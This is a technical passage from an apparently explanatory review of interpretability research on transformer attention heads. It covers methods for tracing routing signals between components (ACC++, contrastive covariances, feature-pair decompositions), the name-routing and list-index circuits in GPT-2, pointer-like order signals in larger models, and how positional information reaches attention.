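Here $m$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. This quantity is above zero whenever the token gets more than an equal share of attention. It is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into contributions from different writers, but a signal can change it a lot while hardly changing the attention weights. For example, if three tokens have scores of 5, 5 and 0, and a signal lowers the last score to −10, the first token's relative attention triples from 2.5 to 7.5, while its attention weight rises only from 49.8% to 50.0%.

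ACC++, the successor by Franco and colleagues (February 2026), works with the attention weight itself. For one head attending from position $i$ to position $j$, the search for query-side signals has five steps:

1. Split the stream at position $i$ into the separate writes of the embedding and all earlier heads and MLPs.
2. Project each write onto each query-side singular direction of the head. Each pair of a component and a direction is one candidate signal. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, there are roughly 7,500.
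3. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the score of every position the head could attend to. For candidate $n$ and position $m$, call this $C_{nm}$. Summed over all candidates, these contributions give the original scores.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight.
5. Remove candidates from the top of the ranking, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold $\tau$. The removed candidates are the signals that the method reports.

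The ranking uses integrated gradients, a standard attribution method. It raises all the scores gradually from zero to their real values and adds up each candidate's effect on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_n = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\Bigl(C_{nj} - \sum_m p_m(t)\,C_{nm}\Bigr)dt$$

The $p_m(t)$ are the attention weights when the scores are scaled to a fraction $t$ of their real values. A candidate gets credit only for raising the score of $j$ above the attention-weighted average, so a signal that raises every score equally gets none. On the key side, the other tokens compete with $j$ for attention, so the method removes what a component writes along a direction at every position.

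Franco and colleagues set the threshold to $\tau = k/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and used $k = 2.5$ for the English John-and-Mary prompts. At the sixteenth token, equal attention would give each position about 6%, and removal continues until the attended token has less than 16%. They chose $k$ from the point where the distribution of attention weights separates near-uniform attention from strong attention. A lower $k$ produces a larger trace, and they have no general rule for setting it.

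The method traces a whole prompt by starting from components that directly affect the answer's logits and applying the search to each attention decision reached in the trace. It therefore uses $W_U$ to choose the starting components, but not to identify the signals between components.

#### One QK matrix for biases and rotations

In rotary models, ACC needed a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens. ACC++ keeps one matrix per head by moving both the rotations and the biases into the stream vectors. Let $W_Q^{+}$ be the pseudo-inverse of $W_Q$, so that $W_Q^{+}W_Q = I$, and let $R_i$ be the rotation for position $i$. With $\beta_Q$ and $\beta_K$ as the query and key biases, the score becomes

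$$s_{ij} = (x_i + c_Q)^\top M_i\; W_{QK}\; N_j\,(x_j + c_K)$$

$$c_Q^\top = \beta_Q^\top W_Q^{+}, \quad c_K = (W_K^{+})^\top \beta_K, \quad M_i = W_Q R_i W_Q^{+}, \quad N_j = (W_K^\top)^{+} R_j^\top W_K^\top$$

Multiplying this out gives exactly the score the model computes, provided the query and key matrices have full rank. Franco and colleagues checked that the matrices are also far enough from losing rank for the calculation to be numerically safe.

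The head applies direction $a_k$ to the transformed vector $M_i^\top x_i$, so the matching direction in the original stream is $M_i a_k$. Because $M_i$ changes with position in a rotary model, each singular direction corresponds to a family of stream directions, one for each position.

#### Results in three models

On the John-and-Mary task, ACC++ traces were much smaller than ACC traces, especially in the largest model:

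| Model | Connections per prompt, ACC | Connections per prompt, ACC++ | ACC++ signals with a description that passed a statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The ACC++ traces were smaller than the ACC traces but still met the attention threshold and matched previously published circuits about as well, which suggests that many of the extra connections in the ACC traces were unnecessary. In all three models, removing ACC++ signals affected the answer much more than removing random signals.

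Tracing each prompt separately also revealed differences that averaging would hide. GPT-2 small used different signals depending on which name came first, while Pythia-160M's signals varied more with the wording. In the multilingual model mGPT, prompts in four languages used many of the same components but partly different signals. The difference between two languages' traces correlated with their syntactic distance (0.83), although four languages give only six pairs.

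ACC++ can identify that an MLP wrote a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write it.

### Do singular directions match the signals?

All these traces rest on the assumption that the model encodes its signals along a head's singular directions. Singular value decomposition doesn't guarantee this, because singular directions must be perpendicular to one another, and a model that represents more properties than it has dimensions can't give them all perpendicular directions.

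Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examined when the assumption should hold. They trained a toy model with 20 features, which are directions that each stand for a property, in 10 dimensions. The model had to reconstruct which features were present, and its one attention head had to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value lined up with the two chosen features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors.

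They also prove what happens with a single pair. Let the columns of $X$ be all the features that can occur in the query token, and let $x_1$ be the one the head should detect. Training leads to the query-side direction

$$a_1 \propto (XX^\top)^{-1} x_1$$

and the key side follows the same formula. If the features spread evenly in all directions, $XX^\top$ is a multiple of the identity and $a_1$ points exactly along $x_1$. Otherwise the direction tilts. Suppose the head should detect a feature along $(1, 0)$ and the only other feature lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the unwanted feature but has a cosine of only 0.8 with the wanted one. A singular direction is therefore best understood as what the head uses to detect a signal, which can differ from the direction in which the writer encoded it.

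To see how large the tilt is in practice, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella estimated how unevenly features spread in GPT-2, using a dictionary of features from a separately trained network. They then gave the toy model's features similar unevenness, and the average cosine between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75. In the toy model, alignment could also persist with rotary position embedding. Alignment became less complete when the head had to detect more features than it had dimensions, and some features then shared a direction.

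Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers tested indirectly whether a head's singular directions match them. If they do, and the head attends because of a few features, a few terms should account for its relative attention. In Pythia-160M, heads in the John-and-Mary circuit typically needed more terms at the start of training than at the end, when they needed one to four. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular directions but kept their strengths, the number of terms no longer fell during training.

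This control rules out the explanation that a few large singular values produce the sparsity. The evidence still doesn't prove that the singular directions align with meaningful features. Real activations tend to cluster around certain common directions, and Franco, Loughridge and Crovella acknowledge that some singular directions may match those instead.

Many of the largest contributions came from directions with the smallest singular values. A channel may therefore determine where a head attends even if a composition score gives it little weight.

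### Choosing a property first

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) choose a property and look for the part of a head's queries and keys that carries it. This avoids the assumption about singular directions of the QK matrix.

For each query vector $q$, they collect keys $k$ that match it on the property and keys that don't, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then average the products $qk^\top$ in each group and subtract:

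$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

Suppose a property takes the value $z = 1$ or $z = -1$ and adds $zu$ to the query and $zv$ to the key. The outer product of these terms is $uv^\top$ when the values match and $-uv^\top$ when they differ, so the property contributes $2uv^\top$ to the difference $\Delta C$. Contributions from properties with the same statistics in both groups cancel. The singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the property's directions in the queries and keys, and the number of large singular values gives its dimension.

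Lee and colleagues first tested this method on small attention heads they had trained on data with two known hidden variables. It found the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for both variables. When the head didn't, the variables overlapped and the estimates became unreliable.

Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B pick out list items of a requested category, such as fruits or animals. Each of five categories took up one dimension. Swapping this five-dimensional part between two keys moved far more attention from an item of one category to an item of another than swapping a random five-dimensional part did. Some attention did not move, so these heads evidently use other signals too.

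Lee and colleagues also studied prompts that put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and then ask where one of them is. A model can find the answer from the object's name or from its place in the order. They isolated the order signal by shuffling the same objects across prompts, and the name signal by changing only the object in question, for example from jam to a pen. The order signal usually took up two or three dimensions and the name signal nine or ten. Swapping either signal shifted some of the attention, and swapping both shifted most of it.

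The same directions can also be used to measure how much of the attention scores they leave unexplained. Lee and colleagues split a query into an order part, a name part and a remainder, which splits each attention score into three corresponding terms. In their example, the remainder still contributes to the scores. If the order and name parts overlap, the split depends on which one is removed first.

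A vocabulary lens suits category signals fairly well but not the order signal, since "the second pair in the list" isn't a token the model is about to output. The swapping method handles both the same way, but it can't find a property that nobody thought to test, and it doesn't identify which earlier component wrote the signal. A swap may also activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

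Kamath and colleagues explain attention with features that they have already learned from a model's activations. A dictionary of such features approximates each stream vector as a sum of directions $d_m$ with strengths $f_m(i)$, plus an error $e_i$. Putting these sums into the attention score gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\; d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n \;+\; \text{terms with } e_i \text{ or } e_j$$

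Each term in the first sum pairs one feature at the attending position with one at the attended position. An induction head should have a large term pairing "the current token is Mr" with "the previous token was Mr". If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so the method is useful only when a few of them dominate.

The researchers add these explanations to attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. Such graphs normally hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show that a head moved information from "Sally" but not why it attended there. The Aunt Sally experiment tested this kind of explanation.

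*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) extends the idea to a head's output by expressing the head's computation as a weighted sum of rules. Each rule applies when one feature occurs somewhere before another, and its weight raises or lowers the likelihood of an output feature.

In both approaches, the explanation depends on the dictionary. A signal with no feature of its own ends up in the error terms or is split among features that describe something else. This is a particular concern for routing signals, which may be faint compared with the rest of the stream.

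### Giving a signal a meaning

Finding a direction that changes attention does not show what the signal means. The most common way to find out is to search a large body of text for the places where the signal is strongest. Franco and Crovella measured how strongly each token in their prompts activates the key-side directions that mover head 9.9 uses, and this strength cleanly separated names from other words.

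An attention score depends on both a query and a key, so ACC++ looks for pairs of tokens. For a query-side direction $p$, the key-side direction that raises the score most is $W_{QK}^\top p$, scaled to length 1. Franco and colleagues search 10,000 documents for pairs of tokens that activate both directions, and a language model proposes a short description of these pairs. A language model with a separate prompt then judges whether the description fits each pair in a mixture of strongly activating and random pairs. The description passes if the judge accepts it significantly more often for the strongly activating pairs than for the random ones.

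On prompts such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the descriptions give a plausible account of head 9.9. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last position. This marker can't identify the correct name when that name comes first, and the traced signals then represent more general repeated structures. Even an accurate token list for "second item in a pair" would be hard to recognise.

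In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) automatically labelled directions in every attention head of Llama 3.2-1B. They took the top three query, key and value directions of each head from its QK and OV matrices, and tested each label by how well it predicted which texts activate the direction. In head 25 of layer 11, one query direction was labelled as words about festivals, and the matching key direction as months, holidays and seasonal events. Setting this pair's singular value to zero weakened the attention that the labels predicted on a text that mentions Halloween and pumpkins. Another pair in the same head responds to phrases about where someone or something comes from, so a name like "Halloween head" would be misleading.

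Many other directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these may carry more abstract signals, which a description of literal text can't capture. They also caution against trusting the high scores, because other researchers have found that automatic labelling produces plausible descriptions even for random features.

The ACC++ percentages call for the same caution, because the test only compares texts that activate a direction with random texts, and many random directions might pass it too. Cho and colleagues also label only the strongest directions, but in Pythia-160M the weakest directions often made the largest contributions to attention.

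A label based on activating texts is a hypothesis about the signal. If a direction responds to "Mary", "John" and "Kelly", it might detect names or just capitalised words. Comparing lower-case names with capitalised words that aren't names can separate these possibilities. Changing the signal and watching where the later attention head that reads it attends then tests whether the model uses the distinction. A signal that passes both tests has a meaning even if vocabulary projection gives a list of tokens that looks random.

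### What each method needs and can miss

A single-run trace is a sensible way to find candidate connections in a model nobody has studied. Path patching can then test the most important ones, and a controlled contrast can test what information they carry.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | Two matched texts, and a new run for each connection if the answer is the outcome | Signals that are the same in both texts, and channels with a backup |
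| Sparse attention decomposition | One run and the reader's QK matrix | Signals that use many directions, and writes from MLPs |
| ACC++ | One run, the QK matrices and an attention threshold | Writers that would take over after a removal, and the inputs that cause an MLP to write a signal |
| Contrastive covariances | A property chosen in advance and many controlled examples | Properties nobody tested, and the component that wrote the signal |
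| Pairs of dictionary features | A trained dictionary for the model | Signals that the dictionary leaves in its error terms |
| Automatic labels for head directions | The head's weights, a large body of text and a language model to write descriptions | Abstract signals, and weak directions outside the labelled set |

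## How do routing signals control which earlier token a later head copies?

In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", a mover head at the last position could copy either name. GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" because earlier heads write a signal at that position that lowers the mover heads' attention to "John". A routing signal like this affects which word a later head copies, but the word itself comes from elsewhere in the text.

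### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this circuit with path patching, working backwards from the logits. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and replaced a head's output with what it wrote when the sentence had three unrelated names. GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and its logit was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name. The main route has three steps:

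1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads such as 3.0 attend to the first "John" and write a signal that marks the repeat and where the name occurred before.
2. At the last position, inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 put about half their attention on the second "John" and copy this signal across.
3. Mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 read the signal through their queries. They attend less to "John", put 59% of their attention on "Mary" and copy it to the output.

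A second route runs through induction heads. At the second "John", these heads attend to the word after the first "John", which they find with the help of previous-token heads 4.11 and 2.2. On repeated text, an induction head would copy that word. Here, the inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a marker of where the first "John" appeared, but Wang and colleagues didn't work out how.

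If the circuit relies on detecting a repeat, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two sentences made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time. With a sentence about "John" instead, it did so 0.4% of the time, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

With all the other heads frozen, the circuit's 26 heads reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference. But the account is incomplete. Freezing all three mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

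### Does the signal identify the name or its place?

The mover heads could avoid copying "John" because of the name itself or its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. Starting with "Mary and John" instead of "John and Mary" reverses the position signal and leaves the token signal unchanged. Replacing both names with unrelated ones keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Making "Mary" the repeated name, which is possible with either order, reverses the token signal. The table gives the resulting logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

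| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of about 7% of the original difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. When the two conflict, the output follows the position signal, so the model favors "John" even though the token signal still marks "John" as the name to avoid.

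The position signal is the same for any pair of names, so it is the only one of the two signals without a token-space analogue in the strict sense.

Most of the position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop that patching the inhibition heads did. Patching in their outputs from sentences with different names but the same positions caused less than 8%. The token signal therefore probably comes from the residual stream at the second "John", which the inhibition heads already attend to.

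It is less clear what "position" means here. Wang and colleagues patched in signals from sentences with a longer opening, and the logit difference barely changed (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the signal doesn't seem to depend on absolute position. They expected it to represent the distance between the two occurrences of "John". But a longer opening changes neither that distance nor the order of the names, so this test can't show which of the two the signal represents.

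### One direction that switches between names

Merullo and colleagues took the component of head 8.10 whose weights best match mover head 9.9 and replaced the head's entire output with a multiple of that component's output direction. Scaling it one way made head 9.9 attend less to the first name, and scaling it the other way made it attend less to the second, whether "John" or "Mary" came first. The inserted vector came from the weights alone, so it contained no information about the names in the sentence. Randomly chosen heads and components with other functions didn't have this effect.

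The attention formula shows what the mover head needs for this to work. Let $u$ be the output direction, $\alpha$ its multiple, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the streams at the first and second names. Ignoring normalisation and the components in between, the inserted vector changes the gap between the two names' scores by

$$\alpha\, u^\top W_{QK}\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

Reversing the sign of $\alpha$ reverses the change. For the same $u$ to work with any names, $u^\top W_{QK}$ must pick up a difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$ that depends on their order, so the keys must also contain an order marker. The "second item in a parallel pair" signals that Franco and colleagues traced in similar sentences are plausible candidates.

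Merullo and colleagues could also control which name head 9.9 avoided by intervening one step earlier, on the two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 that feed the inhibition heads. They added or removed the components' signal at either name.

To measure how much of the normal effect these components carry, the researchers used an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". As the earlier weight edits showed, removing the best-matched component from one inhibition head usually lowers this score by 7–14%. The reverse experiment kept one component in each inhibition head and removed the rest:

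| Components left in each inhibition head | Inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.7 |
| Only the one that best matches head 9.9 | about 0.3 |
| Only the one with the largest singular value | 0.04 |

The direction in which a head can write most strongly evidently poorly predicts what it sends to head 9.9. But the best-matched components retain less than half of the score, which means much of the inhibition depends on other directions.

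Pythia-160M has a similar arrangement, in which one inhibition head, 6.6, writes to mover head 9.5 mainly through one component. Adding the fully trained component to earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

### Choosing from a longer list

On ordinary web text, GPT-2's inhibition heads are active mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. At the end of "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attend to the items already named. Merullo and colleagues therefore built a task with more than two candidate answers. The first sentence lists objects to buy, and the second names them in the order they are bought but stops before the last one, which the model must supply. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small tends to answer with the last object in the first list, even when it is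 wrong.

Scaling a single inhibition component could move head 9.9's attention to the first or the last object, but not reliably to those in between. A simplified calculation suggests why. If the inserted signal has strength $\alpha$ and the keys are fixed, each object's score changes linearly with $\alpha$. If three objects have scores of $-\alpha$, $0$ and $\alpha$, the first scores highest when $\alpha$ is negative and the third when $\alpha$ is positive, so the middle object never scores above both.

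With more dimensions, the signal can select the middle objects too. If the signal is a point on a plane and each object's score rises fastest in a different direction, each object is selected within its own wedge of the plane. With ten evenly spaced directions, each wedge would span 36 degrees, so a small error in the signal could select a neighbouring object.

Merullo and colleagues varied the main components of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together, each from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, and recorded which object in a list head 9.9 attended to most on average. The resulting three-dimensional space had a region for each position in the list. The first and last objects had their own regions, and each added object took up a wedge between them. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and started to break up.

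They then set the components to a point in the region for the correct object. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

These gains show that the later heads can often retrieve the right object when they get a better signal. They don't show that the model got better at working out which object was missing, because the researchers supplied that object's place in the list. Merullo and colleagues think the crowded space is one reason the model fails on long lists. That is plausible, but they varied only three components over a fixed range, and accuracy could also fall because the model loses track of which objects it has already named.

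Larger models have trouble with the task too, although their accuracy falls more slowly. Pythia-6.9B does well up to about ten objects. Nobody has shown that it uses the same kind of index space.

### Could the experiment create the signal it finds?

Changing a direction and getting the expected answer doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a small linear network. The network computes three hidden values from an input $x$, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. $h_1$ never affects the output, and $h_2$ could affect it but is always zero, so only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

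Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, but only along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The two hidden vectors differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along it, so the patch adds $(2,2,0)$:

$$(1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

The first value differs between the inputs, but the network doesn't use that difference. The patch transfers it to the second value, which is normally inactive, so the output changes exactly as if the direction carried the input.

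The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. The layer 8 MLP sits between the inhibition heads and the mover heads but plays little part in the circuit. It has 3,072 hidden values and writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in this hidden space so that patching it would make the model behave as if the names had been swapped.

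They measured the logit-difference effect and interchange accuracy. The logit-difference effect is 0% if the right name keeps its full lead and 100% if the lead disappears. Values above 100% mean that the wrong name is ahead on average. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name. The table also includes Merullo and colleagues' result from patching their inhibition components.

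| What the researchers patched | Logit-difference effect | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Inhibition components | 97.5% | 35% |
| Direction in the stream that most shifts the mover heads' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
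| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The trained MLP direction has a sizeable effect even though patching the entire layer slightly helps the model find the right name. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which contain no learned information about names.

They found a one-dimensional position signal in GPT-2 themselves, in the residual stream at the last position after layer 8. The inhibition heads write along the trained direction there, and removing the part of it that the mover heads' queries don't read leaves most of its effect (127.5%). The direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most shifts the mover heads' attention. Everything the earlier layers write at that position passes through the residual stream, so no earlier component's signal can bypass the patch.

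Merullo and colleagues answer the objection by comparing their 97.5% and 35% with a lower reference of −8% and 0% and an upper reference of 111.5% and 45.1%. This shows that their components affect the model's answer as well as its attention, but it isn't a good test for the illusion. The −8% comes from patching the whole MLP, while the illusory direction scored 46.7%, so a large effect doesn't guarantee a real channel. The upper reference isn't the best available direction either, since the trained direction scored 140.7%.

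A better test is whether patching an MLP's or head's full output has the same effect as patching only the direction. It doesn't for the MLP, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it does for the inhibition heads. Reversing the position signal in the heads' full outputs changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, an effect of about 128% on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different sets of sentences. Still, together with the drop in inhibition when the components are missing, it makes a dormant path an unlikely explanation for the two-name result.

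The components are only part of the signal, though, because the model still avoided the wrong name in 65% of the patches. The objection applies more strongly to the list experiment, because many points in the three-dimensional grid may lie outside the range of signals that GPT-2 writes on its own.

### Answer letters in a larger model

Order signals also appear in much larger models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. After the model finds the text of the right answer, it must output the matching letter, A, B, C or D.

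"Correct letter" heads at the last position attend to the right letter and copy it. Their queries depend on earlier heads that attend to the text of the right answer, most prominently head 18 in layer 24. These heads work together like the inhibition and mover heads, except that the routing signal directs attention toward the right option instead of away from a wrong one.

To isolate this signal, Lieberum and colleagues split each query into its average over many prompts, $\bar q$, and a deviation from it, $\Delta q$, and did the same with each key. The score $(\bar q + \Delta q)\cdot(\bar k + \Delta k)$ then has four terms, and only the product of the two deviations carried significant information about which letter was right. Reducing the deviations to three dimensions didn't hurt performance on ordinary questions. In this space, the keys for the four letters formed a tetrahedron, and the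 queries for each answer pointed towards the matching corner. Four equally distant points need three dimensions, so the number three may reflect the four options. It isn't evidence of the same index space as in GPT-2, where the researchers chose three heads to vary.

The signal seems to depend partly on the labels themselves, rather than meaning only "second option". When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional signal recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The new queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions but were weaker. Changing the separators or removing the introduction made no significant difference. Absolute position probably isn't essential either, since the signal still worked when the researchers moved it between prompts of different lengths.

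Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the signal partly represents an item's place in a list and partly something specific to the letters used as labels. A test with the labels 1 to 4 was less informative because Chinchilla did poorly with them even before any intervention.

### Pointers and addresses

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found an order signal that works more like a pointer in a computer program. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model must say what one character believes a container holds.

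Suppose Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee, and the question is about Carla's drink. The model could copy "coffee" to the last position early on, or it could first store a reference to the second drink and fetch the word later. The researchers distinguished these possibilities with another story, in which Carla comes first and pours tea. They took the stream at the last position from the new story and put it into the original:

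- After layer 56, the patch changed the answer to "tea", so the stream already contained the word.
- Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story.

"Beer" isn't the right answer in either story, so the patch must have transferred a reference to the first drink, which later attention used to copy a word from the original text. This is good evidence for a routing signal whose content isn't the answer token, although the researchers didn't project the signal onto the vocabulary.

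Prakash and colleagues call the reference at the last position a pointer and the matching signal at the drink's token an address. The pointer enters the query and the address enters the key, so the model attends where the two match. Both come from "ordering IDs", which mark whether a character, object or drink came first or second.

The model uses an earlier match of the same kind to find the right ordering ID. It stores the order of the character and the container at each drink token, then compares this with their order in the question. When the researchers swapped the ordering information at the character and container tokens, the answer switched only if they held the drink tokens fixed. Otherwise the swap changed both the pointer and the address, so they still matched.

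An induction circuit puts a copy of the earlier token on the key side only, because the query can use the current token directly. Here the model copies the reference to both the key and query sides. The patches locate these copies by layer and token position, but they don't identify which heads write and read them.

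## What signals about position and grammar pass between components?

The circuits described so far depend on word order. A previous-token head has to find the token one place back, and the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 has to distinguish the first name from the second. Token identities alone aren't enough for this, because an attention score depends only on two stream vectors unless position is added separately. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the stream, while most newer models rotate queries and keys inside attention by amounts that depend on position. A model can also infer position from the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

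### Attending one token back

Suppose the learned vector for position $i$ is $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$, so that successive positions lie at equal steps around a circle. If a head's QK matrix turns the key side forward by one step, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \cos\bigl(\omega(i-j-1)\bigr)$$

and is highest at $j = i-1$, the previous token. The trained vectors in GPT-2 are less regular than this. But Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, found that the position information in its stream also follows a smooth, often spiral curve, in roughly 11 dimensions. The position vector is then a signal like any other in the stream, and later heads read it through their queries and keys.

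Rotary position embedding produces the same kind of cosine without adding anything to the stream. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that this rotation comes after the query and key matrices, whereas learned position vectors come before them. The rotation also does not change the values. A rotary model therefore has no position signal in its stream until a component writes one.

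In Gemma 7B, the fastest pair turns 1 radian per token and the slowest about 1/10,000 of a radian. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found that heads with purely positional attention mostly use the fastest pairs. One of them is a previous-token head in the first layer. They also show how such a head could work. Give every token the same query $\psi$, and make every key equal to $\psi$ turned by one step. A pair that turns $g$ radians per token then adds $\lVert\psi\rVert^2\cos(g(i-j-1))$ to the score, where $\psi$ stands for that pair's two numbers. For the two fastest pairs in Gemma 7B, with $\psi$ of length 1, this gives:

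| Tokens back | Pair turning 1 radian per token | Pair turning 0.93 radians per token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 4 | −0.99 | −0.94 | −1.93 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 1.73 |

A full turn is 6.28 radians, so with the fastest pair alone, the token seven places back scores almost as high as the previous token. Adding the second pair widens the gap between the two scores because it turns at a different speed. Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any fixed maximum text length, a long enough $\psi$ brings the attention on the previous token as close to 100% as one likes.

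The real head resembles this construction only loosely. On a short example, its score for the previous token was about 18 to 45% of the maximum that its query and key lengths allow. Heads that attend to their own position reached roughly 70 to 90%. The fastest rotations don't seem to be essential. When Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models without the fastest quarter of the rotations, they predicted text about as well as models with all of them. Models without any rotations did clearly worse. Slower rotations may work instead, perhaps with longer queries and keys.

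Rotation also affects channels that don't carry position. An induction head should match "Mr" with a previous-token signal at any distance. Most of the length of Gemma 7B's queries and keys is in the slowly rotating pairs, which Barbero and colleagues suspect carry this kind of content. Even a pair that rotates only 0.0002 radians per token turns about a quarter of a circle over 8,000 tokens, which is enough to cancel a match. Removing the rotation from the slowest quarter of the pairs slightly improved the 2-billion-parameter models.

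### Position from the mask alone

A single head with no position information can't reliably attend one token back. Barbero and colleagues prove this using a start token followed by two A tokens. The two As have identical vectors, so a head at the second A gives both the same score, and neither can get more than half the attention.

Several layers together can get around this. Suppose a first-layer head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see. At position $i$, the start token gets a weight of $1/i$, and the head can write this number, $u_i = 1/i$, along one direction of the stream. If an MLP then computes $u_{i-1}$ and $u_j^2$ from it, a later head can use the score

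$$2u_{i-1}u_j - u_j^2 = u_{i-1}^2 - (u_j - u_{i-1})^2$$

which is highest at $j = i-1$. In this made-up circuit, one head writes a number that only later components use, and the number doesn't correspond to any word.

The circuit would be hard to use on long texts. Near position 100, neighbouring values of $1/i$ differ by about 0.0001, so the scores of neighbouring tokens differ by only about $10^{-8}$, and the QK matrix would need enormous weights to separate them. Kazemnejad and others proved that a transformer can in principle recover absolute position from the mask. Barbero and colleagues consider that proof limited in practice because it relies on a theorem that sufficiently large networks can approximate any function.

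### Splitting attention into position and context

Song and Zhong measured how much of the stream depends on position alone. They ran 6,400 texts through each model, averaged the stream vectors at each position across the texts, and subtracted the overall average. The result is the position part, $p_i$. The remainder, the context part $c_i$, includes the token's identity and whatever the model has computed from the text. Ignoring the overall average, each attention score then has four terms:

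$$s_{ij} = p_i^\top W_{QK}\,p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\,c_j + c_i^\top W_{QK}\,p_j + c_i^\top W_{QK}\,c_j$$

In the heads that Song and Zhong examined, the position–position term accounted for most of the attention to neighbouring tokens. The context–context term accounted for most of the attention to identical tokens and to tokens that follow an earlier copy of the current token, as in induction.

This helps distinguish two possible mechanisms for induction. In the second mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described, an induction head's query contains the position of an earlier token, and the key it matches is the attended token's own position. The position in the query varies between texts, so it belongs to the context part of the query, and the match would appear in the mixed term $c_i^\top W_{QK}\,p_j$. The context–context term dominates in the heads shown here, so they probably match tokens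 instead.

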